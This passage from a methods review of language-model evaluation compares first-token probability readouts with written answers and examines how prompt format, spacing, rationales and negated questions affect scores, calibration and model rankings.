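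Their first piece of evidence is that the two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's κ (agreement beyond chance) of around 0.25. If two methods each chose the grammatical sentence 85% of the time, for example, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs by chance, and a κ of 0.25 would raise that to only about 81%. But noise also lowers κ, so a fair benchmark would be the agreement between two wordings of the same question.

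Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's prompted answers reflect its own probabilities more closely than those of other models. They correlated each model's prompted preferences with its own likelihoods and with those of every other model, including some that differed only in their random starting weights. Correlations were higher between more similar models. But after the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's answers predicted its own likelihoods no better than they predicted another model's.

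This is strong evidence that a model does not answer such a question by using its own sentence probabilities. It is weaker evidence that models have two kinds of grammatical knowledge, because one kind could produce the result Song and colleagues found. Suppose every model has learned much the same grammar, and each readout adds its own quirks. Prompted answers and likelihoods would then correlate through the shared grammar, but a model's quirks in one readout would not help predict its quirks in the other.

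A multitrait-multimethod matrix could help decide between the two explanations. The methods could be likelihood and Yes/No questions, and the traits could be agreement and quantifiers, where Ide and colleagues found that the methods had opposite strengths. If each trait is a single competence, then across models, agreement scores from likelihood should correlate more strongly with agreement scores from Yes/No questions than with quantifier scores from likelihood. The researcher would need many models, and several wordings of each question to estimate the noise. If the correlations between methods stayed low after correcting for that noise, the case for two separate quantities would be much stronger.

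## First-token probabilities compared with written answers

When researchers test a chat model with multiple-choice questions, they often record its answer as the option letter most likely to come first in its reply. This method is fast and gives a graded score, but it measures the model's answer only if the reply would begin with that answer.

Instruction-tuned models often begin their replies with something other than an option letter. Some replies repeat the cue "Answer:" first, and others decline to answer. In an example from *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the reply opens with "Sure!", states that the least common multiple of 4 and 10 is 40 (it is 20), and then picks option C, which reads 40. The choice of C follows from that calculation, but the model had not yet written it when the first-token probabilities were measured.

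The rescaled letter probabilities still have an exact meaning: they describe the replies that would open with a letter. Let π be the answer mass, p the rescaled probability of option k, and q the share of all other replies that eventually choose k. If a reply that opens with a letter keeps to it, the share of sampled replies that choose k is

$$P(\text{answer } k) = \pi\, p_k + (1-\pi)\, q_k$$

The readout gives only p. Suppose p is 0.75 and q is 0.20. With an answer mass of 0.95, the model chooses k in 72% of its replies, close to the readout. With an answer mass of 0.04, it chooses k in 22% of them.

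The probability of an opening token may also have little to do with whether the reply is correct. The instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B puts nearly all its probability on one opening token when it answers grade-school maths problems, but *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* reports that forcing the model to start with a much less likely token hardly changed how often it solved the problem. In the base version, accuracy fell as the forced token became less likely, so the first-token distribution did carry some information about success in that model.

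### Letters and text in the models of 2024

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter differs from the written choice. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from the company Mistral, all instruction-tuned, and used a trained classifier to find the chosen option in each reply. These are the results on MMLU when the prompt told the model to give only a single letter:

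| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Comparing accuracies misses most of the disagreement between the two methods. For Llama 2 7B, the methods gave different answers to about half of the questions, but their accuracies differed by only 6.1 points. In most of these disagreements, either both answers must have been wrong, or one method's correct answer must have been offset by the other's correct answer to a different question.

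On 414 survey questions about public issues, disagreement between the first token and the written answer reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. Telling the model to start its answer with a single letter, instead of just selecting an option, reduced the disagreement in five of the six models but didn't eliminate it. Giving the model an example of the desired format worked less well than this instruction, also in five of the six. The example ended with "Answer: C", and C then became Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the single-letter instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly, so the first token mostly measured copying from the example.

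Refusals caused many of the other mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the survey questions. *Look at the Text*, by the same research group, found that the model also refused all 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios, although its first-token probabilities still ranked the answer letters. That ranking may contain information about what the model knows, but it is a poor description of the response a user would receive.

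Llama 2 begins its replies with a space token and Gemma 7B usually begins with "Answer:", so Wang and colleagues also tried reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the chosen letters slightly more stable when the questions were altered, but the written answers were still more stable. Gemma's first-token and written answers disagreed 56.8% of the time, the highest rate of the four models tested, and its MMLU accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer.

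However, stability is a weak criterion, because a model that refuses every question is perfectly stable. The mismatch rates also come from old models, and even among these they were low for Mistral's models and the largest Llama 2.

### Templates and forced choices

Newer models can have the same problem. Lee found in 2026 that a chat template made small Qwen3 models less likely to begin their reply with a permitted tool name, although more of their written answers were readable. The largest relative drop was in Qwen3-1.7B in Korean, from 56.2% of first tokens to 3.0%. Yet the two larger models became better at answering "None" when no tool was suitable. Someone who looked only at the first token could conclude that the template had made the models worse.

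Constrained decoding avoids unwanted openings by blocking every token that cannot be part of a permitted answer. It is the written counterpart of rescaling probabilities over the permitted answers, and it can change the model's decision. In Lee's main experiment, which used prompts without a chat template, it made Qwen3-0.6B more likely to name a tool whether or not one was needed. When the model could write freely in English, it correctly answered "None" on 65.0% of the questions that had no suitable tool. When it had to choose from ten tool names and "None", this fell to 35.5%. Cutting the answer to one line accounted for 6 points of the 29.5-point drop, and the restriction accounted for the rest. On questions that did need a tool, accuracy rose from 26.0% to 43.0%.

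In an exploratory analysis, Lee related this damage to the probability that the restriction removed at the first token. The removed probability did not predict the damage when it was below about 0.48, but the damage rose steeply above that point. Rescaling was therefore fairly safe for these models and this task when the allowed answers held more than about half of the probability.

### Reading the probability after a written rationale

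The text before a readout can change the result, even when the readout is taken at the right position. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) tests this on predictions about shoppers, such as whether a customer would redeem a coupon. All three authors work at Amity, which builds such models. Two of the four tasks use public data, so outsiders can check those results.

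One condition used the rescaled probability of "Yes" at the first token of the reply. In the other, the same model received the same facts but wrote two to four sentences of reasoning before the probability of "Yes" was measured in the same way. Both probabilities were compared with what the customers did.

They measured AUC, the area under the ROC curve introduced earlier. Here it is the chance that a customer who redeemed the coupon scores higher than one who did not. Suppose two redeemers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-redeemers score 0.5 and 0.2. The redeemer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, or 75 points.

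All the models below come from Qwen3.5-27B. Each cell gives the AUC of the immediate readout, then the AUC after the rationale.

| Further training | Grocery coupons, Southeast Asia | Online vouchers, Southeast Asia | Grocery campaigns, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591, 0.613 | 0.637, 0.612 | 0.786, 0.747 |
| Several shopping tasks, answer first | 0.697, 0.682 | 0.664, 0.580 | – |
| Invented personas, answer first | 0.626, 0.531 | 0.664, 0.519 | – |
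| The target task, answer first | – | – | 0.808, 0.778 |
| Shopping tasks, rationale first | 0.721, 0.584 | 0.683, 0.558 | 0.790, 0.698 |

The immediate readout was better in ten of these eleven comparisons, by 1.5 to 14.5 points. The exception was the grocery coupon task using the model without further training, where the rationale helped by 2.2 points. The paper's headline figure of 12 out of 13 includes two other comparisons. In one, the readout after the rationale put all 380 customers in the same category, while the immediate readout had an AUC of 0.766. The other used GPT-5.5, which does not provide probabilities, so the researchers compared the numbers it wrote before and after its rationale. The earlier number was better by 1.4 points.

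Kraisingkorn and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.003 for 12 of 13 comparisons pointing the same way, but this treats the comparisons as independent. Many of them share customers, and all but one share the same original model, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The consistent direction is still hard to dismiss, particularly for the models trained to write a rationale first, which lost 9.3 to 13.7 points.

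The first readout is P(Yes | x), where x is the prompt, and the second is P(Yes | x, r), where r is the rationale. The rationale adds no new facts about the customer, because the model wrote it from x. Kraisingkorn and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck and argue that the model cannot recover evidence the rationale leaves out. This seems too strong, since the original facts are still in the context when the model answers, but the rationale can change how much those facts affect the answer.

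The results for grocery coupons fit this explanation. The best single predictor was the customer's past redemption rate. In the model trained to write rationales, the correlation between this rate and the readout fell from 0.72 to 0.31 once the model had written its reasoning. Only 17% of the rationales mentioned the rate, and many used stock phrases about price sensitivity. In the model trained on the target task, the correlation barely changed (0.74 to 0.72), and the AUC fell by only 3 points. These are correlations across a few models, so they don't prove that neglecting the predictor caused the loss in AUC.

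An empty or neutral reasoning block left the AUC almost unchanged (0.745 and 0.744, compared with 0.748), so the markers around the reasoning did not cause the gap. Sampling three rationales instead of one closed only 28% of the gap, so most of it did not come from random variation between rationales.

Letting a model write before it answers can also help, especially when a problem requires several steps. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that when a model does this, its first-token confidence is not the probability of its final answer.

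Models sometimes reason even when the prompt requests only an answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) separated such replies from the rest on two sets of maths problems. Replies that contained reasoning were 5.9 and 7.5 points less accurate than replies to prompts that requested it. The other replies were 5.5 and 4.2 points less accurate than replies in which the model had to answer immediately. A disagreement between the first token and the written answer can therefore reflect extra computation the model does while writing.

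### Better ranking with worse calibration

The readout that ranks customers best can still give badly wrong probabilities. Kraisingkorn and colleagues compared three readouts from the model trained on several shopping tasks, using grocery coupons that 19.9% of customers redeemed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better.

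| Readout | AUC | Brier score | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes", immediately | 0.697 | 0.469 | 0.759 |
| Probability of "Yes", after a rationale | 0.682 | 0.219 | 0.213 |
| Written number from 0 to 100, before any verdict | 0.689 | 0.149 | 0.222 |

The immediate readout ranked customers best but predicted redemption far too often. When the readout followed a rationale, the average prediction was about right, but the Brier score was still worse than the 0.159 that comes from predicting 0.199 for everyone. Only the written number, a form of stated confidence, had a better Brier score than that constant prediction.

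AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect a bias that raises all of them. Subtracting 2.5 from every log-odds would turn a prediction of 0.76 into 0.21 and leave the AUC at 0.697. More generally, as *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) points out, no strictly increasing recalibration changes a difference in AUC. The immediate readout's overly high predictions could therefore be largely a problem of scale, which a researcher can correct with data on real outcomes. Such a correction cannot undo the changes a rationale makes to the order of the scores.

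*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar split in a different task. Reasoning improved the precision of what models wrote and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 60.8%. But it made confidence worse at separating correct statements from incorrect ones, lowering the AUC by 23.3%. Reporting only one of these measures would make reasoning look either clearly helpful or clearly harmful.

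### What "yes" affirms

Researchers can also find a token in the right place but assign it the wrong meaning. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages to questions about up to 105 short moral stories. They varied the form of the question and the kind of answer the prompt required. They interpreted replies both by applying a fixed rule to the opening word or letter and by having another language model judge what the whole sentence asserted. The study used written words rather than their probabilities, but interpreting the probability of "Yes" requires the same rule to connect the word to a judgment.

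For most pairs of methods, the stories' scores had a median correlation of at least 0.90 across models and languages. When the researchers scored the same replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" by the opening "yes" or "no" and by the full sentence, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99.

The exception was negative questions, where the correlation fell to 0.67 and the two readings disagreed on 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. The full sentences after negative questions still correlated at 0.94 with sentences that the models wrote freely about the same stories. The models' judgments had therefore largely stayed the same, and the fixed rule for interpreting the opening word had produced the wrong reading.

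Someone who answers "Yes" to "Do you not agree with what she did?" may mean "Yes, I agree" or "Yes, that's right, I don't agree". The fixed rule assumed the first meaning. The models followed that rule in an average of 22% of replies to English questions that began with "Do you not", but in 99% when the question began with "Don't you think". The pattern also varied by language and by model. For a Japanese question meaning "Do you not oppose?", three of the models mostly used one convention and three mostly used the other.

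If a model always uses the second convention, reversing the sign of its log-odds solves the problem. But if it uses both conventions equally often, the probability of "Yes" carries no information about its judgment, however high the answer mass is. Scoring such questions with a single rule would produce what looks like severe DIF between positive and negative wordings, even if the underlying judgments were identical.

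The correlations of 0.90 or more are high partly because every model rates the worst acts as wrong and the harmless ones as acceptable, which makes any two sets of scores correlate. When Huang and colleagues removed each story's average across models and each model's own average, the median correlation between free sentences and lettered choices fell from 0.92 to 0.49. The two methods agree well on which stories are worse, but less well on how one model's ratings differ from another's.

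Every model also still leaned towards "no" on plain questions in every language, with an average bias of 0.11. At that level, the share of answers implying that an act was wrong would be 22 percentage points lower when the question asked whether it was "wrong" than when it asked whether it was "right". Averaging over both wordings removes this bias, which would otherwise shift a Yes/No score.

### Written ratings and short answers

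First-token probabilities and written answers agree more easily when the whole reply is a number. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) had six instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rate 582 general statements like "Ducks lay eggs". The models answered seven questions about each statement, including how acceptable, accurate or typical it was. They were prompted to respond with only the number, and nearly all the probability fell on valid ratings.

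The researchers compared the written rating with the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to ratings of 1, 2 and 3, the expected rating is 1.85, but the written rating is 1 if the software always picks the most probable answer. The correlation between written and expected ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 across models and questions.

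The lowest correlation came from OLMo-3-7B on whether a statement claims too much. The written rating was still the most probable one for 97% of statements, so the low correlation does not indicate a conflict between the written and most probable ratings. The expected rating also reflects the probabilities of the other ratings, which the written number leaves out.

Some disagreements come from the way software writes numbers. Suppose each digit is a separate token, and a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to 100 and 0.2 each to 70 and 75. The first digit is then more likely to be 7 than 1, so software that picks the most probable token at each step will never write 100. Abassy and colleagues therefore treat the disagreement they found as an upper limit on how far the written ratings depart from what the models encode.

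A required short answer can still differ from a free one. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers with free replies from 105 models to requests such as "Name a tree". Oak was the most common tree in both, with 94% and 95% of answers. But the most common painter was Picasso in one-word answers and Vincent van Gogh in free replies. The one-word limit left most of the popular answers unchanged but altered the ranking of models by how unusual their answers were, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two conditions. The moral judgments showed a similar pattern.

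Earlier studies of values and opinions conflict on whether question format changes a model's answers. Didenko and colleagues report that Moore and colleagues found answers fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and that Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural effects when models did not have to choose from a list.

### Mismatches that a correct mapping leaves in place

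Disagreements are much larger when researchers replace a rating with the probability of a whole response. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models fixed-scale questionnaires about values and personality. They also measured the log-probability each model gave to prewritten replies to real users' questions. Ratings from 681 people had linked these replies to the same values and traits.

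For each model, the researchers ranked the values and the traits by both methods. Rankings from short and long questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average for values and 0.77 for traits. Rankings from the questionnaires and from the reply probabilities correlated at only 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for traits. Dividing the log-probabilities by length did not remove the gap. The trait correlations are imprecise because each compares only five traits within one model, but the value correlations, which each compare ten values, show the same pattern.

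Choosing the wrong token to score cannot explain this gap, because the second method scores every token of the reply. But the study changed the questions along with the readout, so it does not isolate the effect of using probabilities. A model might also describe itself as helpful on a questionnaire and still give a helpful reply a low probability because of the reply's style. In people, the questionnaires helped predict which replies a person would identify with, so the two sets of items are at least somewhat related.

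Abassy and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they used the same statements for both methods. People's acceptance of the statements correlated at 0.51 to 0.84 with the models' written ratings, but at only 0.39 to 0.46 with the probability the models gave to the statements' endings, such as "carry malaria" after "Mosquitoes". Both scores used the intended tokens. The probability also depended on how common the words were and how often people write such sentences. The rating question largely avoids both influences.

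What a mismatch between first-token probabilities and the written answer implies about the construct depends on its cause. When a model writes "Sure" before its letter, or uses "yes" to confirm a negative, the error is in the scoring. If a corrected score agrees with the written answer, the original mismatch is not evidence that the model has two different beliefs. Rescoring can't recover an answer from a refusal, because no later token contains one. A study of knowledge could treat the refusal as missing data, while a study of how a model behaves with users should count it as an outcome.

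Readouts taken before and after a rationale can both be valid measures, but of different constructs. In Kraisingkorn's experiment, the immediate readout is the better measure of what the model can predict about a customer from the facts alone, because the rationale adds method variance. The readout after the rationale predicts worse, but it is the relevant measure of the judgment that a user receives from a model that explains itself first. No single correction can put the two readouts on the same scale, because they rank the customers differently.

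## Changes in wording, option labels and spacing

After choosing a kind of readout, such as the probability of an option letter, a researcher still has to choose the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the spacing. These choices don't change the question, but they can change the log-odds of the correct answer. A new format may shift the log-odds by the same amount for every item, or by more for some items than for others. Scores may also vary between runs in the same format.

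Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much each source contributes to the variance of scores. It requires the same items in several formats. The score of item i in format f on run r is

$$y_{ifr} = \mu + u_i + s_f + w_{if} + e_{ifr}$$

where μ is the overall average, u is the item's own level, s is the shift common to all items in a format, w is the item-by-format interaction and e is run-to-run noise. If these parts are independent, their variances add up:

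$$\sigma^2(y) = \sigma^2_{u} + \sigma^2_{s} + \sigma^2_{w} + \sigma^2_{e}$$

Tests for differential item functioning detect large values of w on particular items, whereas this method estimates the size of w across a whole benchmark.

Here are invented log-odds for two benchmarks, each with four items and two formats, and no noise:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
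| Benchmark 1, format A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Benchmark 1, format B | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Benchmark 2, format A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Benchmark 2, format B | −1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |

Every item's score changes by 2 units between formats, and the eight scores in each benchmark have a variance of 2.25. Differences between items account for 1.25 of this in both benchmarks. The remaining 1.00 is due entirely to a shift common to all items in benchmark 1 and to an interaction between item and format in benchmark 2. The items in benchmark 1 keep the same order in both formats. In benchmark 2, the two formats have the same average score, but item 3 scores highest in format A and item 4 scores highest in format B.

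The common shift can't reorder items because it cancels when we subtract one item's score from another's in the same format. The interaction doesn't cancel, so it can reorder them. Noise can swap two items on a single run, but averaging over enough runs removes the swap.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, distinguishes relative error from absolute error. Relative error affects rankings. Absolute error also includes shifts shared by all scores, and it matters when a study compares scores with a fixed threshold.

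The same method can compare models instead of items. Changes in their ranking across formats then come from the interaction between model and format. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compares models this way and points out that a single run per condition cannot separate the highest-order interaction from noise. This is less of a problem for probability readouts, because the same weights and tokens give the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. Most of what looks like noise in a readout is therefore interaction with the particular prompt.

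Noise can also be small in written answers. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times in each of two languages. Repeated runs agreed closely. Switching between Chinese and English raised some of a model's scores and lowered others, which is an interaction rather than a common shift. A second prompt also affected some questionnaires more than others, but the researchers ran it about two months later, so model updates may have contributed.

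### Large effects from small changes

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, that formatting can have large effects. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only capitalisation, separators, spaces and the style of option labels. For each task they sampled ten formats and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for Llama 2 13B was 76. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

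Spread is a range, so it grows with the number of formats tested. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would increase the spread by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks. Spreads from studies that tested different numbers of formats are therefore not directly comparable.

Spread also doesn't show how much of the effect is interaction, but it can be roughly compared with what independent changes would produce. If a change of format affected each of 1,000 items independently, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats would be at most 1.6 points, and the spread over ten formats would average at most about 5 points. Half of the observed spreads exceeded 7.5 points, so in many tasks a change of format must have shifted many items in the same direction.

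A format can make items move together by favouring one label on every question. To correct for this shift, batch calibration averages each label's log-probability over many questions and subtracts that average from the label's score on each one. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested this correction on eight newer models. It significantly reduced the spread in six and raised average accuracy in all eight, which suggests that shared label shifts cause a good part of the format effect. The correction worked much less well when 90% of the questions had the same answer, because it then also removed a real difference in how often each label was correct.

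Changing the format also changed which model did better, which could not happen if it shifted every model's score equally. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

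Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A new prompt may change only the wording of a correct answer, and a rigid scoring rule may then fail to recognise it. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark, and compared the usual scoring with that of a second language model, which judged whether each written answer matched the correct one.

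On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates with the usual scoring, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. Rankings of models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models:

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
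| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

But on these three benchmarks, the usual scoring was itself a probability readout, because Hua and colleagues compared the likelihoods of the answer options. Their results therefore show that the written answers were stable while the readout was not, which is reassuring for users of the models but a problem for researchers who rely on option probabilities.

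The templates may explain some of the instability. Five of the 12 templates told the model to put other words, such as "The answer is", before its choice. A readout taken directly after one of these prompts is in the wrong position, an error the researcher could correct.

Readouts are more stable when the prompt shows where the answer goes. Seleznyov and colleagues put two worked examples in the same format before each question, then measured accuracy both from option probabilities and by exact match on written answers. Across ten formats, the average standard deviation of accuracy was 1.5 to 4.5 points for the probabilities, depending on the model, and 5.5 to 16 points for the written answers. Sclar and colleagues found a similar contrast. When they ranked options by probability, 11% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 24% when they matched the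 start of the written answer.

Hua and colleagues' reply therefore explains much of the extra variation in rigidly scored text, but not the variation that remains in probabilities. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points by ranking probabilities, which involves no text extraction. The standard deviations of 1.5 to 4.5 points in Seleznyov and colleagues' study would produce spreads of roughly 5 to 14 points over ten formats, so the newer models in that study don't look clearly more stable on this measure.

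Accuracy can also stay stable when a template's effect depends on the question. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's written answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates, and on 48% of the questions at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The software always picked the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these changes. Gains on some questions must have largely offset losses on others, as in benchmark 2.

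### Which part of the prompt matters most

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (*The Unsampled Truth*, 2026) measured how much different parts of a prompt shift the whole distribution of answers. They asked 13 instruction-tuned models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to answer two personality questionnaires as each of five personas. They wrote or collected five versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the option symbols (such as 1–5, A–E or I–V). Combining these gave 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each pairing of persona and item.

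For each prompt they read the probabilities of the five possible ratings and rescaled them to sum to one. They compared prompts by the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For ratings from 1 to 5 it equals

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left| F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \right|$$

where F(k) is the total probability of ratings up to k. If one prompt gives 0.6 to a rating of 3 and 0.4 to a rating of 4, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8, the distance is 0.4 of a scale point.

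On the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality questionnaire, the average distance between two prompts for the same persona and item ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 points, depending on the model. In most models, changes to the task instruction and option symbols shifted the distribution most, while paraphrases of the item or persona shifted it less. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction, and Llama models to the symbols.

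Low answer mass does not explain these shifts, because the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models put less than 2.2% of their probability outside the permitted ratings, yet their average distances were 0.63 and 0.58. These distances give stronger evidence than the accuracy results do that a readout can depend on format even when the model answers in the expected place.

Schwager and colleagues also compared the prompt effects with the effect of changing the persona, the only part of the prompt that should affect the answers. They divided the variation explained by the other four parts by the total explained by all five. This share exceeded 50% for some items even in the 14-billion-parameter models.

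But the share depends heavily on which personas were chosen. Five people with more distinct personalities would probably have produced a larger persona effect and a smaller share for the prompt. The instructions also differ in wording. Some use how much a statement "applies to you" and others how much "you agree" with it, which may not be exactly the same question. In a different application, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that the choice among three prompting strategies, including its interaction with the model, accounted for little variance compared with other sources.

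The analysis also treats each questionnaire item separately. If letters produce higher ratings than numbers on one item, the method counts this as an effect of option symbols whether or not the other 43 items shift the same way. A shift common to all items and an item-by-format interaction therefore look the same in these results. The researchers could separate them by analysing all the items together and keeping the direction of each shift, which a distance measure discards.

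### One space before the answer

In an option-letter prompt, the space after "Answer:" can belong to the prompt or to the answer. In one version, the prompt ends with the space and the researcher scores "D". In the other, the prompt ends with the colon and the researcher scores " D", a single token that contains both the space and the letter. Both versions produce the same text but use different tokens. Published studies and evaluation software use both.

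*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two ways of tokenizing the space before the answer letter, as a separate token or as part of the letter's token, on 15 models. On MMLU, every model was more accurate with the combined token, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the gain was significant for 13 of them. The largest gain on any benchmark was more than 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. The tokenization also changed which model ranked first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the separate space, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the combined token.

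Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, fell in most models. It dropped from 7.4 to 1.7 points for the base Gemma 3 4B but rose from 3.9 to 4.9 points for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so the version with higher accuracy did not always have better calibration.

Results with numbered options support the explanation that the tokens cause the difference. The Llama 3.1 tokeniser always splits " 1" into a space and a digit, so the two versions produce the same tokens. Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly 62.21% in both, compared with 61.47% and 63.93% when the options had letters. Katz includes leading spaces in the scored answers to match how text is usually split into tokens.

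With the separate space, putting the choices before the question lowered the same model's accuracy from 61.47% to 44.52%. A base or tuned model could lose more accuracy from an unfamiliar layout than from the tokenisation of the answer.

### Are tuned models more sensitive to wording?

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that instruction tuning increased the effect of wording in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, even though it exposes a model to many ways of asking for the same thing. They took 1,000 questions from each of two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and sampled 12 written answers to each question, divided equally among several paraphrases. They converted the answers into numerical vectors that reflect similarity in meaning and calculated how much of the variance lay between paraphrases.

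With two paraphrases and six answers to each, the share between paraphrases on Natural Questions was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model. Cox and colleagues calculate that a model unaffected by wording would still have a share of about 16.7%, because small samples differ by chance. The chat model's share was higher in all eight comparisons across the two datasets, by 0.7 to 6.6 percentage points.

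The share can rise even if wording moves the chat model's answers no further, because it also depends on the variance within paraphrases. If the variance between paraphrases is 1 and the variance within them is 3, the share is 25%. If the variance within them falls to 2, the share rises to 33%, even though the effect of wording is unchanged. Tuning often concentrates a model's answers in this way. The researchers also sampled text instead of reading token probabilities, so the log-odds of particular answers may not show the same pattern.

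Llama 2 dates from 2023, and results from newer models point in a different direction for at least one kind of format change. *Mind the Gap* includes four pairs of base and tuned models. The table shows how many points of MMLU accuracy each gained when the space and letter formed one token:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.70 | 0.34 |
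| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The base model's accuracy changed more than the tuned model's in three of the four pairs. This weakens any general claim that tuning makes readouts more sensitive to format, though it does not contradict the Llama 2 result, since spacing and paraphrase are different changes. A better test would give newer base and tuned models the same paraphrases and compare the variance of the log-odds itself, not just its share of a total.

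### What averaging over formats can repair

Averaging each item's score over several formats reduces the error from any one of them. With n_f formats and n_r runs of each, the error variance that affects the ranking of items is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{w}}{n_f} + \frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_f\, n_r}$$

and the error in their absolute level also includes σ²_s / n_f. Repeating the same prompt reduces only the noise term, so it hardly helps a probability readout. New formats reduce every term.

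Kishore illustrates this with simulated ratings of language learners' written requests. Repeated runs of a single prompt and model agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients from 0.91 to 0.94. But the reliability of one rating was only 0.74 when other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable. Averaging five runs of one prompt raised it to 0.78, while averaging one run each of four prompts raised it to 0.84.

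Cox and colleagues found some evidence of a similar benefit in real models. They used the variation among 12 answers to predict whether a model was right. Spreading the answers over six paraphrases instead of one raised the chat model's AUC from 79.2 to 83.6 points on TriviaQA and from 68.1 to 73.1 on Natural Questions. The base model's AUC hardly improved.

Averaging over many prompts can reduce error less than expected from the number of prompts. Schwager and colleagues propose averaging over their 625 prompts to remove the effects of format, but they haven't tested this. Those prompts use only five sets of option symbols, so averaging divides the error variance from the symbols by 5, not 625.

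Averaging can also remove a shift completely if the design balances it. If a model favours the letter A, a researcher can rotate the options so that every answer appears under every letter equally often. The result then depends on whether the researcher averages log-odds or probabilities. Suppose an answer has log-odds of 1, and two formats shift them by +2 and −2. The average of the log-odds is still 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, but the average of the two probabilities, 0.95 and 0.27, is 0.61.

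Seleznyov and colleagues found that averaging probabilities over formats significantly reduced the spread in four of eight models but lowered accuracy, sometimes because one format performed badly. Taking a majority vote over formats worked better for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, reducing the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task without lowering average accuracy. But a vote discards the probabilities, so it is unsuitable when the researcher needs a graded score.

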